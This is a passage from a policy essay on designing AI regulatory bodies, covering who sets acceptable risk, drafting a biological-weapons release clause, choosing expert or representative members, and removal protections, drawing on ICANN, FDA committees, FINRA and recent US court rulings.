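People who think ICANN's board has broken the bylaws can take it to an independent review panel. In 2017 a panel found against the board for rejecting Amazon's application to run .amazon. Governments led by Brazil and Peru had objected, and the board had deferred to them without properly examining their reasons. The groups that make up ICANN's community can also recall directors, which gives the board another reason to respect the limits.

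Even so, critics have accused ICANN of making policy. In 2013 it was preparing to add hundreds of new domain endings, and trademark owners feared that strangers would register their names under all of them. ICANN's staff decided that an owner could protect its exact trademark and up to 50 previously misused variations. ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholders Group (NCSG) complained that the staff had acted unilaterally and contradicted the GNSO's recommendations. ICANN rejected the complaint, saying the staff were only implementing existing policy. The NCSG was a party to the dispute, so its account is partisan, but it had a point, because giving more names to trademark owners leaves fewer for everyone else, and the staff had made that trade-off. ICANN later added two shorter procedures through which the GNSO can settle questions that arise during implementation.

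Another dispute tested the ban on regulating content. The company that runs .sucks promised in its contract to forbid cyberbullying and pornography there, and ICANN can enforce that promise because the bylaws exempt contracts from before October 2016. The GNSO then recommended that companies applying for new domain endings be able to make similar promises, and the board worried that enforcing them would break the bylaws. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* describes how the community split. Trademark lawyers argued that ICANN does not regulate a company by holding it to restrictions it volunteered for. The firms that sell domain names replied that ICANN would have to make decisions about content. In their example, a .backyardchickens ending bans roosters, and ICANN has to decide whether a farmer may post a picture of the rooster that fathered her hens. Changing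 this part of the bylaws requires approval from at least three of five community groups, with no more than one against, and by the spring of 2024 a change looked very unlikely.

The ban has held up fairly well, but ICANN can run the naming system without judging websites, whereas an AI body would have nothing to do if it could not judge whether a model is dangerous. An AI body could still copy ICANN's division of labour, with one group writing the threshold and the group that applies it able only to accept it or send it back.

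### Who fixes the acceptable risk

None of the main designs for AI bodies separates policy from the people who apply it as fully as ICANN does. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has strong powers and very few of the limits described above. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were met. Under OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can also require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI sets the acceptable level of risk by writing those thresholds, and the committee can tighten it in a particular case. That power may well be the most valuable thing about the committee, because it works even if management writes lax thresholds. But the commitments don't specify when members should be stricter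 than the thresholds, so members who use the power will be making policy.

Ball's plan moves the decision outside the company. A government commission would license several private organisations, each of which would write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To limit mission creep, the commission would judge applicants only on technical ability and would have no broad power to make rules.

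The commission would therefore stay out of policy, and the private organisations would set the acceptable risk. Developers would have some influence over it too, because they could choose the most lenient organisation. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent organisation's licence. Every developer it had certified would then lose the protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. But the commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's mistake, and it would probably act only after somebody had been hurt. Ball can fairly reply that the present arrangement is no more democratic. Without a statute, judges and randomly chosen jurors decide how careful a developer should have been, and they also do so after the harm. He also suggests that legislators could later set targets for the private organisations, such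 as a number of harmful incidents, which would return part of the choice to elected officials.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill along similar lines. The governor signed it in September 2026 together with AB 1405, and the new laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation helps settle who is competent to check a developer, but an auditor also needs a standard to check against. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, including thresholds they set themselves. Legislators defined a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They set no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, so an auditor who checks a company against its framework is applying the company's own choice about how much risk is acceptable.

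*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes splitting the work into three parts. One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", without any funding from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND, which has national security experience, alongside a civil liberties group. The split should make capture harder, since a developer that pays for testing tools can't use the payment to soften the definition of "safe". But it doesn't make the choice of acceptable risk any more democratic, because the people who write the specifications make that choice and the public can't replace them.

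OpenAI's federal blueprint would let the government's testing centre advise on a release but not block it. The blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, but doesn't supply them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology went through the text clause by clause and found the same gap throughout. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

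Khan also points out that the centre would develop its measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development with the developers, and partly from their data. She argues that whoever defines these measures defines what counts as dangerous. If the centre missed its deadline, she suggests, it could get a time-limited extension, instead of the developer automatically getting permission to release. OpenAI could answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good definitions, and that the blueprint offers principles for Congress to fill in. That is reasonable for a blueprint, but if Congress enacted it without adding definitions, the companies would end up writing them.

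| Design | What the body does | Who fixes the acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's committee | Oversees safety and can halt a release | OpenAI, though the committee can be stricter |
| Ball's plan | Private organisations certify developers that join | Those organisations, from which developers choose |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Validates auditors | Whoever writes the standard, which under SB 53 is mostly the developer |
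| Nguyen and colleagues | Separates specifications, testing tools and evaluation | The specification writers, without industry money |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal centre tests models and gives advice | The developer, until Congress sets a limit |

None of these designs clearly has an elected body set the acceptable level of risk. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government must have the final authority over standards, and it objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address" the risks. But "adequately" is as vague as "unacceptable". If Congress put that word into law without defining it, agency officials would choose the level of risk. That may be better than leaving the choice to developers, but elected officials still wouldn't be making it.

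### Rules, principles and fast-moving technology

Legislators have a reasonable case for staying vague, because AI changes faster than they can amend a statute. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare specific rules, such as a requirement to test models under a particular protocol, with principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that isn't sure what developers should do.

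The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, closely monitoring how developers follow them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, even though their incentives differ from the public's. The paper accepts that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

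This seems to conflict with Tucker, who wants a rule for the objective, but the two positions are mostly compatible because a legislature can instruct the body differently from how the body instructs developers. The legislature can set the maximum level of risk in a firm rule, and the body can let each developer decide how to stay below it. If the legislature also gives the body only a principle, the members have to decide what "safe" means before they can judge any developer's practices.

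Objectives can go out of date too, although usually more slowly than methods. A limit on how much a model may help a novice make a weapon will probably make sense for longer than a limit on the computing power used to train it. Someone still has to update the tests, and Khan points out that a body that revises its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most, usually the developers. She would require public notice, comments and reasons for changes to binding requirements. That slows the body down, perhaps by months, so it makes sense to use the full procedure only for changes to the limit and a shorter one for replacing a test question.

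### Redrafting one clause

Suppose a legislature is setting up a public agency, and the draft mandate instructs it to "prevent unacceptable risk". For biological weapons, the legislature could replace that phrase with something like this:

1. The agency shall bar the release of a model unless it is satisfied that novices who use the model complete the reference tasks less than 10 percentage points more often than novices who have only a search engine. The whole 90 per cent margin of error must lie below 10 points.
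2. The reference tasks are the harmless laboratory procedures in the schedule. A novice is an adult with no laboratory training since leaving school.
3. The model shall have the safeguards that it will have on release. Skilled testers shall first spend 100 hours looking for ways round them, and the novices may use whatever the testers find.
4. The agency may replace a task that has leaked with one that novices find equally hard without the model. It shall publish its reasons.
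5. The agency may not change the numbers, add other dangers or consider what competitors are doing. It shall refer such questions to the legislature within 14 days, and the existing clause applies until the legislature amends it.
6. A developer, or an organisation that represents people at risk, may ask a court to cancel a decision that breaks this clause.

Suppose that 24 of 200 novices succeed using a search engine (12 per cent), and 36 of another 200 succeed using the model (18 per cent). The difference is 6 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 6, so the true difference could plausibly be 12 points and the agency must bar the model. If the developer pays for a trial with 800 people in each group and gets the same percentages, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The highest plausible difference is then 9 points, and the model can go on sale. Under this clause, uncertainty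 counts against the developer, which has to pay for the testing needed to reduce it. The legislature has made that value judgment in advance, so the testers don't have to.

A legislator could explain the clause to a voter, which meets Tucker's test. The figure of 10 has no special scientific basis, and another legislature might prefer 5. Replacement tasks have no expiry date, because going back to a leaked task would help nobody.

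Members still have some discretion. Two tasks can be equally hard for unaided novices while a model helps far more with one of them, so a member who wants stricter limits can choose that one. Drawing replacement tasks at random from a pool approved by the legislature would reduce this problem. Members must also decide who counts as a skilled tester, and whether giving a model to 50 selected companies is a "release". The clause should define "release", because developers will certainly ask what counts as one.

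The clause also works only if results on harmless tasks predict results on dangerous ones. If they don't, the agency could follow its mandate perfectly and still let a dangerous model through. A large trial may also take months, so the agency would need a quick written test to decide which models require one. If it made that decision too leniently, dangerous models could skip the trial.

The biggest loss is breadth, because "prevent unacceptable risk" covers every danger and the new clause covers only one. The legislature could write similar clauses for hacking and other known dangers, but not for a danger that nobody has thought of. For such a danger, it could let the agency hold back a model for 30 days in an emergency, although the members would then be making policy for that month. They would have to publish their reasons and refer the matter to the legislature at once, and the hold would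 end unless the legislature extended it.

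## Experts, representatives and the choice of members

The clause on biological weapons mostly requires its agency to answer questions of measurement, whereas the phrase it replaced, "prevent unacceptable risk", left members to decide how much risk was acceptable. These jobs call for different people, so the choice of members should depend on how much the mandate leaves them to decide.

### What experts know and whom representatives speak for

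An expert on a subject answers questions about it correctly more often than most people do, including questions nobody has asked before. Becoming one usually takes practice with feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that such intuition deserves trust only when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

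A tester who attacks a model's safeguards quickly learns whether the attack worked, but someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years gets no such feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, and found that they did hardly any better within their own subjects than outside them. A panel can therefore include experts on whether a model writes working attack code but nobody with a proven record of predicting what attackers will do with that code.

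Representation is a looser idea. *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, separates several meanings of it. A member of a governing body can resemble a group, act for it, or have its authorisation. A former hospital patient resembles hospital patients. A lawyer from a patients' charity acts for them if she pursues their interests, even if she has never been ill. A member elected by patients' associations has their authorisation.

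A person may have one of these qualities without the others. The former patient may own shares in a developer, and the elected member may never speak to a patient again. Pitkin thought neither resemblance nor authorisation was enough, and described representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

By that standard, the public members who sit on many regulators' boards are not necessarily representatives. A public member is someone with no tie to the industry that the regulator oversees. A retired judge, for example, can meet that definition without resembling the public, having its authorisation or knowing what it wants.

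### Matching the members to the work

If a body only administers policy, it needs experts. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't depend on whose interests are at stake, and a member appointed to protect someone's interests would have a reason to distort it. If the body also makes policy, expertise gives its members no special right to choose between the interests of banks and hospitals, so the people affected should have a say in that choice.

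Giving those people reserved seats creates its own problem, because a member who is there to win something for a group will bargain. Suppose a body has one member each for banks, workers and hospital patients, and decides by majority. One proposal gives banks early access to a security tool, which benefits banks by 5 points and harms each of the other groups by 3. Another limits the use of AI to replace staff, which benefits workers by 5 points and harms each of the other groups by 3. Each proposal would lose two to one on a separate vote, but both pass if the members for banks and workers agree to support each other. Banks and workers then gain 2 points each and patients lose 6, which leaves the three groups together 2 points worse off.

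Bargaining can also help. If each proposal took only 2 points from each of the other groups, the same deal would leave the three groups 2 points better off overall, although patients would still lose 4. Legislators often make deals like this, but voters can remove them for it, a check that members of a governing body usually don't face.

The danger of appointing representatives seems greatest on a body that is supposed to stay out of policy. A union official on a panel that only reads test results can't win anything for her members there, so she has a reason to push for a wider remit. But if a body's mandate is vague, its members will have to make trade-offs whether or not they include representatives, and a body made up only of experts may make them without noticing.

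### When more votes lead to better answers

The mathematical case for letting a group of experts vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a correct answer, that each member is more likely than not to find it, and that members make mistakes independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes more reliable as the group grows.

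Suppose five experts must judge whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If nine lay members are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right only about 73 per cent of the time, and it would take roughly 60 such members to match the five experts. If some widespread misunderstanding made each of the nine right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right just 27 per cent of the time, and adding members would lower that figure further.

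The experts' advantage depends heavily on independence. If all five rely on the same faulty benchmark, they all give the same answer, and the panel is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one expert alone. If instead two trained at one laboratory, two at another and one at a university, and only people from the same place share mistakes, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. A drafter who can't find five independent experts can therefore still get most of the benefit by choosing people with different backgrounds.

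Voting procedure helps too. Members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to vote one at a time, so later voters could follow earlier ones. In 2007 the FDA had them start voting simultaneously.

Condorcet's calculation treats all mistakes alike, but wrongly barring a harmless model and wrongly releasing a dangerous one harm different people. The number of votes needed to bar a model determines how often each mistake happens. For the same five experts, the figures are:

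| Votes needed to bar a model | Dangerous models barred | Harmless models barred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1% |

Choosing between these rows is a policy decision, even for a panel of scientists only, so the mandate should fix the voting rule. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that if the required majority or the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) is too high, a board may be unable to adopt some decisions, which biases it towards inaction. If a model can go on sale unless the board objects, that bias favours release.

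The theorem doesn't apply to a question with no correct answer, such as whether banks or hospitals should get a powerful security tool first. If five experts vote four to one for the banks, we learn only what those five prefer. Another five might reasonably prefer the hospitals, and adding more experts wouldn't make the result more accurate.

### What drug committees show about ties to industry

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or taken its money, or hope to. The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from the FDA's committees, which advise on whether to approve new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

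Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who served on that company's advisory board and on no competitor's had about five times the odds. If a member without ties would vote for the company half the time, members of these two groups would do so about 60 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors didn't vote measurably differently from members with no ties.

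The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies presumably prefer advisers who already like their drugs, and a vote in a company's favour may be correct. The votes of members with conflicts of interest may also have little effect on the outcome. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, looked at meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding these members would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs but wouldn't have changed which side had the majority.

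A rule about existing ties also misses rewards that come later. *Hidden conflicts?*, Charles Piller's 2018 investigation for *Science*, found that of 107 physicians who had voted on such committees, 40 later received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of the drugs they had voted on or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million. Much of this may be innocent, since companies want to work with leading specialists, but a member who expects such payments has a reason not to annoy the company. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules and stable careers that would make testing AI a profession, so that evaluators don't treat it as a step towards a job at a developer.

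When an AI body rules on a single model, it seems sensible to prefer experts with ties to several developers over those with ties to one, because the competitors' interests pull the other way. But a release threshold binds every developer, and they might all want it to be lax. If they do, an expert with ties to five of them has five reasons to agree. Pham-Kanter's result is weak evidence about thresholds, because the members she studied voted on one company's drug at a time.

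### FINRA's public majority

FINRA, the brokers' regulator, limits the industry's influence by giving public governors a majority on its board. In 2024, 12 of its 23 governors were public, 10 came from the industry and one was the chief executive. According to FINRA's *Election Notice 20260406* (2026), a governor loses the seat at once if a majority of the other governors determines that the governor no longer fits the class he or she was elected to fill. A public governor who takes a job at a brokerage would therefore probably have to leave. Nguyen and colleagues mention a subtler risk, "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire new conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities.

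The public majority originated in a scandal. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar at the time. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

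In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the resulting order imposed 14 undertakings on NASD. One required substantial independent representation of the public and others outside the industry. Another protected an internal audit function that reports to a committee with a majority from outside the industry.

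On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones on its board. According to Bureaucracy Times, the board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. Of the seats held by public and industry governors, the public share would range from 5 of 12 (41.7 per cent) on the smallest board to 9 of 19 (47.4 per cent) on the largest.

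This would change who can win a vote by more than one would expect from the percentages. On the smallest board, 7 industry governors would outvote 5 public governors and the chief executive. On the largest, 10 industry governors would hold exactly half the votes, so they could block any motion but would need one more vote to pass one. Public governors could not win without support from industry governors, even if the chief executive sided with them.

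FINRA's case for the change has some merit. FINRA sold Nasdaq in 2006, so it no longer profits from the market whose dealers it regulates. Its professional staff control enforcement decisions, the SEC supervises it, and its audit committee would keep a public majority. FINRA also argues that the change would let a wider range of firms take part, by size and type, and help the board make better use of their knowledge.

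But the sale of Nasdaq removed only one conflict. Brokers still pay FINRA's fees, and most would prefer mild rules. The filing would also allow industry majorities on the regulatory policy and nominating committees. The nominating committee proposes candidates for the public seats, so brokers could gain a good deal of influence over who represents their customers.

Comments on the filing are due by 4 December, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* listing. FINRA is applying separately for relief from the 1996 undertaking. By October, only two of the SEC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's One-Commissioner Quorum Rule Raises A Larger Question* (2026). Very few officials could therefore remove a safeguard that has lasted three decades. Anyone who copies FINRA's public majority for an AI regulator should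 probably put it in the statute.

### Choosing members for AI bodies

Google's experience in 2019 shows how much the first appointments matter. It announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics, including Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the head of a drone company. Thousands of employees signed a petition against James's appointment, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, publicly resigned from the council. Google closed it about a week after announcing it, before it held any of its four planned meetings.

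Many Americans shared James's views, so one could defend her appointment as representation by resemblance. Her critics replied that the council should protect the people those views would harm, which is representation in the sense of acting for someone. Neither side could point to a group that had authorised any of the eight members, because Google had chosen them all, and so they ended up arguing about what Google thought.

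Schuett and colleagues conclude that someone with enough time and expertise, often a special formation committee, should make the first appointments. They would usually let the board choose its own later members, because the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. But members who choose their successors may keep choosing people like themselves, including people who share their mistaken views of the risks.

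Most of the boards in their paper have between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take on more cases and include a wider range of people. A smaller one can agree more easily, but a single conflict of interest does more harm. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They suggest that senior people may find it easier to get information and influence decisions, which matters most on a board that can only advise.

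Good members can't make up for a board's lack of power, though. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of 11 people. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed that the boards of AI companies include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which she released on 1 October and which is not yet a bill. The framework would also require AI companies to have a federal charter. A new federal authority would oversee the companies, with advice from a bipartisan council of state attorneys general.

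The specialist has a seat because of their expertise. Workers can authorise the union representative, who then answers to them. No particular group authorises a public-interest advocate or holds them to account, so the value of that seat depends on who fills it. If the company's other directors choose the advocate, they can look for someone likely to agree with them.

Three directors would be a minority on most boards and might change little. In 1994, Germany stopped requiring newly formed stock corporations to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers, while older ones had to keep them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies formed shortly before and after the change. It found no effect on wages, and the companies with worker directors invested slightly more, if anything. Worker directors therefore seem to do less financial harm than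 feared, but a minority of seats also seems unlikely to change a company's direction. The seats might still be useful in an AI company, because a safety specialist on the board can learn that management has ignored a warning. Jayapal doesn't rely on these directors to control releases, since high-risk systems would also need federal approval.

Nguyen and colleagues would reserve places on an AI regulator for allied governments and public-interest organisations. They argue that the EU, British, South Korean and Japanese authorities will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. A government can at least claim that its citizens authorised it, so the governments' places would give some foreigners a voice they don't get from American elections. People in countries that aren't American allies would gain no voice from these places. Allied governments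 also have their own AI companies to promote, and may bargain for them.

Secrecy makes it harder to give allies seats. Nguyen and colleagues expect the tests to produce findings that are sensitive for national security, and would classify the most detailed ones. An allied representative might have to vote on a model without seeing the evidence against it, or the United States would have to share details of an attack that it would rather keep secret.

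Even the expert seats are hard to fill with people who have no ties. Paul Christiano ran a safety team at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and led safety work at the federal testing centre. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed him while he was advising the US government, and he recuses himself from matters where the two roles conflict.

Recusal works fairly well for decisions about one company's model but less well for general rules. A threshold that binds OpenAI also binds every other developer, and an adviser who stepped aside from every such question would have little left to advise on. Recusal also removes people from the cases they may know best. If one of the five experts in the earlier example steps aside, the remaining four reach a correct majority 82 per cent of the time and tie 15 per cent of the time. A small panel therefore needs substitutes,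 or at least a rule for ties.

### An expert panel and a representative chamber

Experts and representatives could sit in separate bodies. An expert panel could estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, and report the full range of estimates if the evidence is poor. A chamber of representatives could decide how much risk to accept, who gets early access to a dangerous tool, and what happens to a model while the experts disagree. The panel would then apply the chamber's limits. This would reduce the pressure to skew test results, because the people measuring the risk wouldn't also be bargaining over it. Allied governments could sit in the chamber, because it could set a limit without seeing the details of a particular attack.

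Britain has tried a mild version. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the public health service should pay for, and expert committees assess what each treatment achieves for its price. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on moral questions, such as whether a patient's age should count. In 2006 most council members favoured giving some extra weight to people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt such a rule, reasoning that other patients would then go without care. The argument was respectable, but it concerned the kind of moral question NICE had created the council to consider, which shows that experts can overrule a chamber that only advises, even on questions of value.

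The members of a chamber could come from elections, from organisations such as unions and patients' groups, or from a random draw. A draw makes it hard for a developer to build ties with members before they are chosen and, with enough seats, produces a chamber that roughly resembles the public. A group that makes up 10 per cent of the population has a 39 per cent chance of getting no seats in a chamber of nine, but a 4 per cent chance in a chamber of 30. However, members drawn at random have no mandate from the public and no constituents to consult. Elections give members a mandate, but the people whom frontier models might harm do not form an obvious electorate.

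The chamber would also depend on the panel to understand the risks. If the experts present three possible limits, all lax, the chamber may never learn that a stricter one was practical. The chamber should therefore have money to hire its own advisers, and dissenting panel members should be able to address it directly.

Splitting the work between the panel and the chamber also slows decisions, which matters if testers find on a Friday that a model already on sale can shut down hospital computers. The panel could have the power to suspend a model for a few days if the model meets a test for danger that the chamber has already set, and only the chamber could extend the suspension. A danger that nobody foresaw would need a short emergency hold, which the chamber could confirm or lift on Monday.

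## Removing and recalling members

Some members of an expert panel or representative chamber will stop attending, hide a conflict of interest, or decide matters outside their mandate, however carefully they were chosen. Someone has to be able to replace them. But anyone who can replace members also has power over what they decide, so it matters who can replace them and what must be proved first.

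### Ways to lose a seat

| Way out | What happens | Reason needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal at will | An authority named in the rules dismisses a member | None |
| Removal for cause | The authority dismisses a member for misconduct or a similar fault | A ground listed in the rules, usually after a hearing |
| Recall | The constituency that chose a member ends the term early | Often none, but enough votes |
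| Non-renewal | A term ends and the appointing authority chooses someone else | None |
| Abolition | Whoever created or funds the body ends it | None |

A principal who can't use one of these methods will often try another. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, rather than dismissing the office's experts. Protection against dismissal is therefore worth little to members who serve very short terms, or whose budget the principal sets every year.

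Long, staggered terms slow a principal down. Suppose a body has seven members with seven-year terms, and one term ends each year. A new appointing authority that arrives just after one of these appointments waits a year to fill its first seat and four years to fill its fourth, which gives it a majority. If it could remove members at will, it could replace a majority in a day. In practice the wait is usually shorter than four years, because people die, fall ill or take other jobs. If each member has a 10 per cent chance per year of leaving early, the authority has a 72 per cent chance of choosing a majority within three years.

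Four years is a long time to wait if the members have drifted. In the earlier example, the members moved from the agreed strictness of 55 to 75, which pleased the trust but not the investors, who wanted 40. If the investors could dismiss members at will, they would replace them with people who prefer 40, not restore 55. If dismissal needed the consent of both principals, the trust would refuse and the body would stay at 75. The body could return to 55 only if someone other than the two principals could dismiss members for abandoning the agreed standard, and if the mandate were precise enough to show that they had abandoned it.

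Easy removal also makes members less willing to report problems. Suppose a member learns that a model due for release next week can shut down a hospital's computers. If she values her seat three times as much as reporting this, she will report it only if she thinks the chance of dismissal is below one in three. The principal may never have to dismiss anybody, since members who expect to be dismissed for reporting will stay silent. If it does dismiss her, it will probably claim that she had drifted, and outsiders who can't see the test results won't know whether to believe it.

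The charter of Meta's Oversight Board allows the trustees to remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for the member's content decisions.

### Central bank governors

Economists have tried to measure the damage done by easy removal by studying central banks. A government that wants cheap credit before an election can dismiss a governor who refuses to cut interest rates, and inflation may follow. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) examined 72 countries over the four decades to 1989. In developing countries, the central bank's legal independence predicted inflation poorly. The turnover of governors predicted it much better, and countries that replaced their governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Argentina, for example, replaced its governor nearly once a year.

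Later work weakened this result. De Haan and Kooi (2000), in *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?*, studied 82 developing countries in the 1980s and found the relationship only when they included countries with very high inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor's replacement more likely. Once they accounted for this, turnover no longer clearly predicted inflation.

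Some of those central bank governors may have lost their jobs because they performed badly, which is a legitimate reason for removal. Turnover is also a crude measure of political pressure, because it includes governors who left voluntarily for jobs at banks and misses those who kept their posts by doing what the finance minister asked. The studies are decent evidence that legal protection can mean little in practice, but weak evidence that frequent removal causes bad policy. The question would be even harder to study for AI, which has no equivalent of the inflation rate.

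### What American law still protects

When Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to regulate company auditors, it tried to protect the board's five members from dismissal. The SEC appointed them, but could dismiss one only after a hearing, and only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing their authority, or failing to enforce the rules without a reasonable justification.

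In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, the rule that the SEC could dismiss members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board only for cause. The justices assumed that the president could likewise dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, and the Court held that two layers of protection left the president unable to supervise the board. The ruling left the board in place but allowed the SEC to remove its members at will.

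In June 2021, under a chairman chosen by President Biden, the SEC dismissed the board's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for all five seats. Two commissioners objected that the majority had acted hastily and without a standard that could guide later dismissals. In July 2025, after Trump had returned to office, a new SEC chairman asked Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. The SEC announced no finding of misconduct in either case. Each change came within about six months of a new president's inauguration, so the board's leadership now seems to change with the presidency. People who want voters to control regulators may accept this, but it probably won't satisfy an auditor planning for the next ten years.

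The Supreme Court has since removed most of the protection that remained. The ABA Journal reported that in March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. The law allowed him to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

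The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three powers that the Court counts as executive: issuing rules that bind private parties, judging cases within the agency, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. A federal commission that could bar an AI model would almost certainly have at least one of them. The president could therefore dismiss its members at will, even if Congress had limited the grounds for removal.

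Chief Justice Roberts argued, in a passage quoted by Texas Standard, that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". He has a point, because voters can punish a president for what his appointees do but have no such influence over a commissioner he can't dismiss. But removal makes the president accountable only if voters learn why he dismissed someone, and a president who removes a commissioner over an embarrassing test result doesn't have to give a reason.

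Justice Sotomayor's dissent argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. She and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known their independence would disappear.

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold the protection of Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition to rely on. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow: the administration had dismissed Lisa Cook for cause but had not let her argue her case.

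Congress can still limit a president's control. It can require Senate confirmation of members, set a quorum, or require a supermajority for important decisions. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority party a say, unless the president had dismissed that party's members.

A quorum requirement can also let a president disable a commission by dismissing its members. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, he left it with fewer than the three members it needed to decide cases. If AI models could go on sale unless a commission objected, a president could prevent all objections by dismissing enough commissioners, whereas if models needed approval first, the same dismissals would keep new models off the market.

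### OpenAI in November 2023

None of these rulings limits how a company protects the members of its own board, and OpenAI's directors had very strong legal protection in 2023. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business had no shareholders, so its directors chose one another, and a majority could dismiss a fellow director or the chief executive without giving a reason. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote.

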